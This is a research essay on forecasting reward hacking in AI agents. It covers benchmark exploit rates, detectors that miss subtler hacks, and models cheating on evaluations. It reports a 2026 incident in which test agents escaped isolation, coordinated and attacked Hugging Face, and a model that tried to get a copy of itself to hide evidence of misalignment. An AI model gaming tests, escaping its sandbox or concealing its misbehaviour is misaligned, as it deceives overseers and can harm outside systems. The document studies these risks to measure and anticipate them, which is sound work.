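Thaman's benchmark provides the best direct evidence that task difficulty affects exploit rates. Each task has a standard version and a hard version with the same exploits available, but the hard version takes more work to solve honestly because it has larger data, tighter limits and more checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, GPT-4o from 0.9% to 4.1%, and o3 from 11.8% to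 19.6%. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 isn't statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across all the models is.

A forecaster can't use a single multiplier to convert hack rates on standard tasks into rates on hard ones. GPT-4o's rate rose more than fourfold and o3's by about two-thirds, though o3's rose more in percentage points. Easy tests can also show the right pattern but the wrong rates. Exploit rates rose on both Thaman's simple tasks and the full-size ones when agents had to complete several steps in a row, but with five steps the average rate was 2.3% on the simple tasks and 8.1% on the full-size ones.

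Zhao and colleagues also found larger gaps between visible and held-out test scores when the reference program was longer. The largest gap was 21 points for reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, though the fit was loose ($R^2$ = 0.21).

But the need to cheat in order to pass can't explain every violation. Luo and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 on 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both had passed. Fable 5 alone had a violation on 25 of them, and Opus 4.7 alone had one on a single task. Opus 4.7, the older model, had apparently solved those 25 tasks honestly, so it's unlikely that Fable 5 cheated because it had no other way to pass. OpenAI's models show the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 Codex had none, and the judges had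 accepted at least 41 of the older model's passes as legitimate.

Researchers can separate a model's need to hack from its willingness to hack by removing the exploit and checking whether the model still succeeds. Luo and colleagues did this for one robot-modeling task that three models had passed by finding the answer online. They blocked internet access and gave each model three new attempts. Fable 5 passed once, and the other two models failed every time. Repeating this test across a benchmark would give a forecaster $s$ and the two hack rates.

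### Training can raise or lower the rate

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture, initial training and size (671 billion parameters). DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. In Thaman's tests, V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero 13.9%, while their success rates were similar, at 77.8% and 81.2%. The comparison shows that size alone would be a poor basis for a forecast, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two training procedures differ in several ways.

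Developers also test for reward hacking themselves and can lower the rate by training against the exploits they know about. Thaman suggests that such training explains the Claude 4.5 models' near-zero rates on standard tasks, though the increases on hard tasks suggest that its effect is incomplete. This is especially a problem for public benchmarks. Once developers know a benchmark's exploits, they may lower its hack rate by training against those exploits, with little effect on others.

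### Detectors disagree and miss hacks

Measured hack rates can depend as much on the definition of reward hacking as on the model. When Gabor and colleagues had GPT-5 judge runs of Claude Sonnet 4, it classified 4.5% as reward hacking in the strict sense. The figure rises to 25.3% when "heuristic" solutions are included, such as a program that works properly on small inputs but prints 0 for all large ones. A model that replaced strict reward hacks with heuristic solutions could therefore appear to improve under the strict definition without becoming more honest.

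Detectors can also miss hacks. To check his automatic rules, Thaman read 50 runs that they hadn't flagged and found no hacks. But a sample of 50 is too small to rule out hacks in almost 6% of unflagged runs, a rate higher than the measured exploit rates of eight of his 13 models. He also warns that the rules may not recognize new kinds of exploit, and he treats his rates as lower bounds.

A detector that misses the same share of hacks in every model still shows whether the hack rate is rising or falling. But if newer models hack more subtly, the detector can miss a larger share of their hacks, which can reverse the measured trend. Suppose the true hack rate rises from 10% to 15% between two releases, while the share of hacks the detector catches falls from 80% to 40%. The measured rate then falls from 8% to 6%.

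### Cheating also distorts measures of ability

Hacking can also affect the horizontal axis. METR (2026), an organization that tests frontier AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. For example, Sol used some intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests.

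| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ so much partly because Sol cheated on long tasks, which largely determine the result. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos under the standard method.

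Sol's position on a plot of hack rate against time horizon depends on how cheating is scored, and the lowest and highest estimates of its time horizon are more than four doublings apart. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without the exploit, but counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. A test that gives the models little opportunity to cheat would be a better choice for the axis.

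### The reversal of September 2026

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra offer a test of this kind of forecast. Suppose that, before their release, someone had drawn a straight line through each developer's two previous hack rates, as reported by Luo and colleagues, treating releases as equally spaced.

| Benchmark | Developer | Two earlier releases | Straight-line forecast | Newest release (95% interval) |
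|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Anthropic | 24.5%, 73.5% | 122% | 11.1% (4.4–25.3) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 1.9%, 68.3% | 135% | 0% (0–3.9) |
| SWE Atlas | Anthropic | 4.0%, 10.0% | 16% | 2.0% (0.4–10.5) |
| SWE Atlas | OpenAI | 0%, 4.2% | 8.3% | 0% (0–8.6) |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenAI | 1.3%, 12.8% | 24% | 0% (0–5.4) |
| MCP Atlas | Anthropic | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0.3% (0.1–1.9) |
| MCP Atlas | OpenAI | 0.5%, 3.8% | 7.1% | 0% (0–2.0) |

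The forecasts for SWE-Bench Pro exceed 100%, which is impossible for a rate. Extending the log-odds instead gives possible rates, 96% for Anthropic and 99.6% for OpenAI, but these are also far too high. Different spacing between the releases wouldn't have helped, because any forecast that continued the rise would have missed. Predicting no change would have been closer, though still off by more than 60 points for both companies. On other benchmarks, the linear forecast did fine where the rate barely changed, as with Anthropic on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require outside tools. For OpenAI on SWE Atlas, the forecast falls just inside the interval, so those data can't reject it.

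Two earlier points are a very weak basis for any line because they don't show how much the rate normally varies from one release to the next. After September 2026, there is some information about this variation. For both developers, the rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose and then fell by at least 49 points between compared releases. A forecast for the next release that accounted for these swings would have to cover most of the range from 0 to 100%.

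Chance can't explain the drop on SWE-Bench Pro, as the intervals for the old and new models are far apart. Differences in which tasks were counted explain only about 7 points of the 62-point drop. Luo and colleagues count violations only among tasks that a model passes, so if a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, the task leaves the count. Fable 5 passed 52 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 (66.7%) and Fable 5.1 on 4.

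The newer model also seems able to do much of the work without cheating. On at least 20 of the 24 tasks where Fable 5 had cheated, Fable 5.1 passed without a detected violation.

It is much harder to say whether the newest models are less disposed to hack. Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to the internet and to project histories, so they decline to attribute the drop in hacking to better alignment. If GPT-6 Astra couldn't reach the official solutions during testing, we can't infer from its 0% rate what it would have done with access to them. Fable 5.1 still had seven violations involving such solutions across the five benchmarks, down from 33 for Fable 5, so it could reach at least some of them.

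Anthropic's drop is also narrow. On the four benchmarks other than SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 had violations on 8 of 433 tasks and Fable 5.1 on 6. Even this small difference may come from how the tests were run. On SWE Atlas, Fable 5 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5.1 had one, and a task counts as a violation if any successful attempt contains one. If three independent attempts produce a violation on 10% of tasks, one attempt would produce one on about 3.5%, close to Fable 5.1's 2%. OpenAI's decline is broader. On the same four benchmarks, its previous models had violations on 22 of 334 tasks, and Astra had violations on 1 of 317.

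These counts leave out every failed run, so a model that tries to cheat but still fails the task adds nothing to the violation rate, although the attempt would reveal a good deal about its disposition. Fable 5.1 failed 34 of the 70 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and we can't tell from the published rates how many of those failures included an attempt to cheat.

A more worrying possibility is that the models learned to evade detection. In June, before either model came out, METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to do this. OpenAI had shared incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR had seen Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that recognizes a test might also behave well only during the test. Luo and colleagues' data don't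 show that either happened with Astra or Fable 5.1, but a low rate of detected violations can't rule it out.

Independent measurements would help, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation report for Astra or Fable 5.1; its list goes from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5.5. The most useful next experiment would be to run the old and new models in identical environments where they can still access the official solutions, give each model the same number of attempts, and count attempts to cheat in failed runs as well as successful ones. If the new models still hacked far less, changes in the test setup could no longer explain the drop.

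## Exploits that weak systems cannot carry out

All the forecasts so far depend on weaker systems hacking at least occasionally. But some exploits require an ability that weaker systems lack, such as finding an unknown flaw in the software around a test. The measured rate of these capability-gated exploits stays at zero until some system acquires the ability, which is the most serious objection to predicting reward hacking from weak systems.

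### Three factors in a hack rate

The objection is easier to assess if we split the hack rate for a single exploit into three factors:

$$h = p_{\text{idea}} \cdot p_{\text{can}} \cdot p_{\text{choose}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{idea}}$ is the probability that the system comes upon the idea of the exploit during a rollout, $p_{\text{can}}$ is the probability that it can carry it out, given that it has the idea, and $p_{\text{choose}}$ is the probability that it goes ahead, given both. With these definitions the product is exact.

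If $p_{\text{can}}$ is zero in every weak system, all their hack rates are zero, and the forecaster can fit curves that stay at zero forever as well as curves that rise at the next model. The log-odds line from the comparison of releases can't be fitted, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The forecaster also can't tell from the zeros how high the rate will go once it rises, as two invented systems show.

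| | $p_{\text{idea}}$ | $p_{\text{choose}}$ | Hack rate while $p_{\text{can}} = 0$ | Hack rate once $p_{\text{can}} = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 36% |
| System B | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0009% |

A forecaster can recover some of the missing information by counting failed attempts. System A would often try the exploit and fail, while System B would almost never try. But a system that predicts it will fail may not try. Training also doesn't reinforce an exploit that never works, so attempts may stay rare until the first success and then quickly become common. A weak system's attempt rate is therefore somewhat informative, but it may be far lower than its successor's.

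### Sudden drops in small control policies

The classic evidence for the objection comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. For each one, they trained networks of different widths and depths, with parameter counts spanning two to four orders of magnitude, and measured the true reward.

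| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger policies? | Was the drop sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
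| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell sharply at a particular size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behavior. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

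The best-known example in "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" is a highway where self-driving cars join from an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards the average speed of all the cars. Smaller policies have the self-driving cars merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stop the self-driving cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic never slows down.

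In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 21 travel at 18 meters per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 20 meters per second and the average over all 21 is about 19, so the proxy reward is higher. Over a one-kilometer trip, merging gives an average travel time of 56 seconds. If the car stops and arrives after an hour, the average rises to 219 seconds, even though the other 20 cars arrive sooner than they would have if it had merged.

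The small policies may have been able to do this too. Every policy controlled the cars' acceleration, so even the smallest could presumably have braked. More likely, training never led the small networks to the strategy, which would make this a case of low $p_{\text{idea}}$, though "idea" is a loose term for such a simple network. In the COVID case, the smaller policy seems more likely to have lacked the ability. The larger policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, and doing this takes some skill at anticipating an outbreak. True reward fell because it also includes a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public can see a reason for them.

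The insulin result is open to dispute. The larger policies lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and true reward fell only because Pan and colleagues defined it as the cost of treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the larger policies must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they prevented. A poor patient might object to the expense, but many other patients would consider this good treatment.

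In the other four cases, larger policies did not have lower true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger policies steered better, shot less and survived longer, which also raised their game score because the game awards points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane in place at the start of the level, which gave them a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

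Pan and colleagues also varied ability in ways other than policy size. When they let a policy set the cars' acceleration more precisely, proxy reward stayed about the same but true reward fell. In Riverraid, the proxy that underweights smooth movement did no harm as policies got larger. With longer training, however, true reward rose and then declined, which a forecaster who varied only policy size would have missed.

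Checking whether proxy and true reward are correlated in a weak policy would often have been falsely reassuring. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation across 30 rollouts, using one checkpoint from the first 1% of training and another from the point of highest proxy reward. The correlation was positive in most of the cases where hacking occurred. The exception was the highway case, where the correlation was negative and might have served as a warning.

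These experiments support a narrower claim than the objection makes, namely that true reward can drop suddenly as policies grow and that a trend through the smaller policies wouldn't reveal this. They don't establish that $p_{\text{can}}$ was zero before the drop. The policies were also small networks that learned a single task from scratch, whereas a language model's training text describes many ways of cheating, so its $p_{\text{idea}}$ may be well above zero before reinforcement learning begins. Among the language-model experiments already described, the closest parallel is the early decline of Raychev and colleagues' largest policy, though that concerns when a decline starts, not a jump at a certain size.

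### Abilities that only look sudden

One reply to the objection, drawn from a wider debate about language models, is that $p_{\text{can}}$ is rarely zero, only too small to measure. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the models' answers.

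Their argument rests on a simple model. Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability

$$q(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative, so that $q$ rises smoothly towards 1 as $N$ grows. If the score is 1 only when all $L$ tokens are right, and errors are independent, the model succeeds with probability $q^L$. Many exploits are all-or-nothing in the same way. For one that takes 20 steps, $q^{20}$ is:

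| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

A test of 500 rollouts would probably record no hacks for either of the first two models and about 60 for the third. Someone who saw only the hack rates could conclude that the ability appeared suddenly in the third model, even though the chance of getting each step right had been rising across all three.

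Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The share of fully correct answers seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With a larger set of problems, even the smallest model got more answers fully right than chance would predict. The researchers also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

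Not all jumps disappear under a smoother score. Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer and still saw sudden improvement on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuous changes under continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate" and argues that Schaeffer and colleagues used too strict a threshold to count them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the matter as contested.

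Partial credit is useful for forecasting, but only to a limited extent. It addresses only $p_{\text{can}}$, and someone must already know the steps of the exploit to give it. People also ultimately care about whether the exploit succeeds, and an agent that completes 19 of 20 steps hasn't hacked anything.

Even with a better score, a policy can switch to an exploit abruptly while its ability to carry out the exploit grows gradually. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.6 on both the proxy and true rewards. The exploit earns a proxy reward of 1 if it works, which happens with probability $p_{\text{can}}$, and 0 if it fails, and its true reward is 0 either way. A policy that maximizes proxy reward should switch to the exploit once $p_{\text{can}}$ exceeds 0.6. As $p_{\text{can}}$ climbs smoothly from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of rollouts that attempt the exploit therefore jumps from 0 to 100%,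 and true reward falls from 0.6 to 0. A similar switch may explain some of the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues saw.

A forecaster could measure how often an exploit works in smaller models and how much reward they get from honest work, then estimate the model size at which the exploit would start to yield more reward. Hacking may appear later than this estimate suggests, because a policy must sample the exploit during training before it can learn to prefer it.

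### Fine-tuning weak models to find the threshold

When a weak model performs no better than chance on a task, a forecaster can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task, and see whether the ability appears. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned this into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a lower level of general ability than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning data lowers this level further.

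They measured general ability by pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Performance on a task follows a bent line,

$$\text{Perf} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B,$$

where $L$ is the model's loss, $B$ is roughly chance performance and $E$ is the loss at which improvement begins. With $D$ fine-tuning examples, the bend moves according to

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

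The forecaster fine-tunes weak models on different amounts of data, fits $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$, and then reduces $D$ to the few examples that would fit in a prompt. This predicts where a model without fine-tuning will begin to improve.

For the main test, Snell and colleagues used the open OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including checkpoints from partway through training. They fitted the formula to the smallest model's checkpoints and tested it on the other two models. On all four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8k, CommonsenseQA and a test of grammatical judgment called CoLA), the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true one. This is impressive, but they compared alternative formulas on the same four benchmarks, which may make the best one look more accurate than it is.

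Snell and colleagues then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a prediction could succeed. On MMLU, they could predict emergence using models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8k, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8k, one prediction narrowly failed between two that succeeded. They cite OpenAI predictions that held across a 1,000-fold increase in computing power, but those were for abilities that models already had to some degree. A factor of four is a small step between models. For comparison, the two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested differ by a factor of 26 in parameters alone.

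Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which all three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored below 0.2%. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can test this prediction because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

Applying the method to reward hacking would involve fine-tuning weak models on examples of an exploit. This tests $p_{\text{can}}$ and deliberately removes the other two factors, because the training gives the model the idea and rewards it for going ahead. Even the final prediction is for a model that has seen a few examples in its prompt, whereas an agent in ordinary use has to find the exploit unaided. Telling a weak model about the exploit has the same limitation but takes much less compute (discussed in the section on hints).

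The method also needs training examples, and even the smallest training sets often contain a few hundred. A forecaster can write those for a familiar trick such as hard-coding test answers, but not for an exploit that nobody has carried out. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Measuring the parts of an exploit

A weak system may sometimes succeed at each step of an exploit that it can't complete. Suppose an exploit has four steps. The forecaster can measure the success rate of each step by starting some rollouts from the beginning, others from a state in which the first step is already complete, and so on. If the rates are 50%, 40%, 10% and 2%, multiplying them gives an estimated $p_{\text{can}}$ of 0.04%, or one in 2,500. A test of 500 attempts at the whole exploit would probably produce no successes, but 500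 attempts at the hardest step alone should produce about ten.

If every weak system has a success rate of zero on one of the steps, the product is also zero, and the original objection applies to that step instead. But the forecaster still learns which ability to watch for in the next model.

The product is accurate only if the prepared states resemble those that the system would have reached by itself. It can be far too high if the system handles each step well but can't combine the steps into a whole plan. The *SpecBench* database had a similar problem, because its features worked separately but not together. The product can also be too low if there is an easier route to the same reward that the forecaster didn't think of, or if several agents pool their skills.

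Like fine-tuning, measuring the parts addresses only $p_{\text{can}}$, but it has an advantage because many exploits share the same parts. A model that gets better at finding security flaws is probably also gaining the ability to carry out exploits that nobody has described yet. A forecaster can therefore warn that some new class of exploit is becoming feasible, but cannot predict which one a system will use or whether it will use any.

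### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to cheat on the test were a main cause, and that an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for most of the activity. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated and about 700 that joined the attack.

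In June, METR had detected an unusually high rate of cheating in Sol, which gave some warning that such models would choose to cheat. The research model's own training contained more specific signs. OpenAI reports that on May 8 an agent stuck on an impossible task tried to reach the internet without permission and failed. By May 26, other agents had succeeded, partly by sharing information. A count of only successful exploits would have missed the May 8 attempt.

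An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people leading the response to a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the activity was. After the attack, OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around their tasks. It found this trend with monitors that it had improved using lessons from the attack, so it is hard to say whether anyone would have seen the trend in time.

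OpenAI did not build an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task until after the incident. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and setup used in OpenAI's products could cut the rate of such compromises more than 100-fold. If the model's skills stay the same, most of that change must come from $p_{\text{idea}}$ and $p_{\text{choose}}$, so a forecast made under one set of instructions may be wrong by a factor of 100 under another.

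METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. For such exploits, $p_{\text{can}}$ may be zero in every test of a single agent, even if that agent is the same model that later takes part. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that six months earlier, the typical publicly known reward hack was a single agent editing its tests or reading an answer file. She had expected a few separate escapes, not hundreds of agents working together.

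The incentive would have been hard to predict as well. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack couldn't have raised the agents' scores. Someone who calculated which exploits would raise the real proxy reward would therefore have left this one out. $p_{\text{choose}}$ depends on the reward that an agent expects, which can differ from the reward it would get.

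The incident therefore supports only part of the objection. Weaker or earlier systems did show signs of at least the unauthorized internet access and communication. The scale of the cooperation is more likely to have appeared without warning, but testing this would require giving weaker models the same tasks and the same opportunity to communicate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether misbehavior emerged suddenly. If they answered that question regularly, we would learn how common capability-gated exploits are.

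### Exploits that nobody has listed

Everything the three replies offer is an estimate of $p_{\text{can}}$, mostly for exploits that a forecaster can describe. A system's overall hack rate also includes the exploits missing from the list. If different exploits rarely occur in the same rollout, it is roughly

$$H \approx \sum_{\text{listed}} h_k + \sum_{\text{unlisted}} h_k.$$

A forecaster who lists ten exploits and expects each in 0.1% of rollouts can predict that about 1% of rollouts will contain one of them. This prediction puts no upper limit on $H$, because the second sum could be any size. That sum may also grow as systems improve, since a stronger system can find ideas that neither the forecaster nor any weaker system found.

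Broader categories help to some extent. The agents in July used security flaws that nobody knew about, so no list could have included them. But someone could have written down the category "an agent with an impossible task will attack the systems around it", and OpenAI's training runs contained an example two months before the attack. With such a category, the forecaster can track attempts of any kind, including failed ones. However, broad categories are harder to detect reliably, and a forecast about them gives developers less idea of what to fix.

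Pan and colleagues concluded from the phase transitions they observed that extrapolating trends isn't enough to make AI systems safe. They recommended looking inside models for new behaviors before they become dominant, and proposed detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one (covered in a later section). Both approaches need at least an early version of the strong system. For an exploit that nobody has listed and that depends on a new ability, tests on weaker systems alone can justify little more than a warning that the ability is getting closer.

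## Estimating rare hacks from a small number of samples

Sometimes a weak system can carry out an exploit but does so too rarely for the exploit to appear in a test of ordinary size. A forecaster can still put an upper limit on the hack rate, and can often estimate the rate itself with far fewer rollouts than it would take to see many hacks by chance.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a policy hacks in a share $p$ of its rollouts, and the rollouts are independent. The chance that $N$ rollouts contain no hacks is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one is

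$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

After a clean test, the forecaster can ask how large $p$ could be before a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $N \log(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no hacks in 3,000 rollouts, $p$ could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a training run of 60,000 rollouts would contain about 60 hacks, even if training didn't raise the rate. Training can raise it a great deal, as in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where two models went from a hack rate near zero to 80–90%. Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate doesn't always lead to an earlier onset of hacking (a later section covers this).

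The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find no hacks. It is not the probability that this policy's rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on what the forecaster had reason to believe before the test.

The rule gives too low a limit if the rollouts aren't independent. Suppose the 3,000 rollouts are 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the exploit works only on tasks with a certain flaw. If none of the 30 tasks has the flaw, the other 99 attempts at each task add no information about how common the flaw is. The effective sample size is 30, and almost 10% of all tasks could have the flaw. The limit is also too low if the detector misses some hacks. For example, if it catches only half of them, the limit for 3,000 independent rollouts doubles to 0.2%.

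Reducing the upper limit on the hack rate to one in a million would take three million rollouts with no hacks. That may be practical for short answers but not for coding agents that work for hours on each task.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A rollout either contains a hack or doesn't, so a clean test doesn't show how close the policy came to hacking. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled output contains the behavior. Two prompts with elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion would probably both look harmless if sampled once.

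In a large deployment, most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will be:

1. Take $m$ test prompts and estimate the elicitation probability $p(x)$ of each prompt $x$.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi(x) = -\log(-\log p(x))$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small probabilities.
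3. Keep the ten highest scores. About one prompt in $m$ should score above the highest, two in $m$ above the second highest, and so on.
4. Write $S(\psi)$ for the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, and fit a straight line to the ten points, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
5. To find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, set $S = 1/n$ and solve:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

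(The paper prints $b$ with the wrong sign here.) Converting $Q(n)$ back to a probability gives $\exp(-e^{-Q(n)})$, the forecast elicitation probability for the riskiest of $n$ prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws approaches one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share plotted against the threshold is a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models that elicitation scores should be of the Gumbel type, which is a reasonable guess but has not been proven.

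The line implies that $-\log p$ for the riskiest prompt falls as a power of $n$. In the invented example below, the forecaster tests 1,000 prompts and finds that $-\log_{10} p$ falls by a third between the one-in-100 prompt and the one-in-1,000 prompt. The remaining rows continue the pattern.

| Number of prompts $n$ | $-\log_{10} p$ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
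| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Someone who sampled each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. The other is the chance of seeing the behavior at least once if the model answers each of $n$ prompts once, which is

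$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr).$$

This is the formula for a clean test, but with a separate probability for each prompt. It is probably the most useful of the three for reward hacking, because a hack can be nearly certain across many tasks even if it is very unlikely on each one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two kinds of behavior other than reward hacking. One was giving out dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. The other was answering multiple-choice questions with a misaligned action, such as the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For these questions, they generated 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast behavior in deployments up to about 1,000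 times larger, and compared the results with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Quantity | Average error in powers of ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
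| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Much of that error comes from a few very bad forecasts. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. When Jones and colleagues increased the number of test prompts from 900 to 90,000, the share of forecasts within a factor of ten rose to 86%.

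In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues chose one specific output, such as a sentence containing the dangerous information, and computed its exact probability from the model without sampling. A forecaster could do this for a particular line of cheating code, but an agent can write the same exploit in countless ways, so the method is hard to apply to reward hacking.

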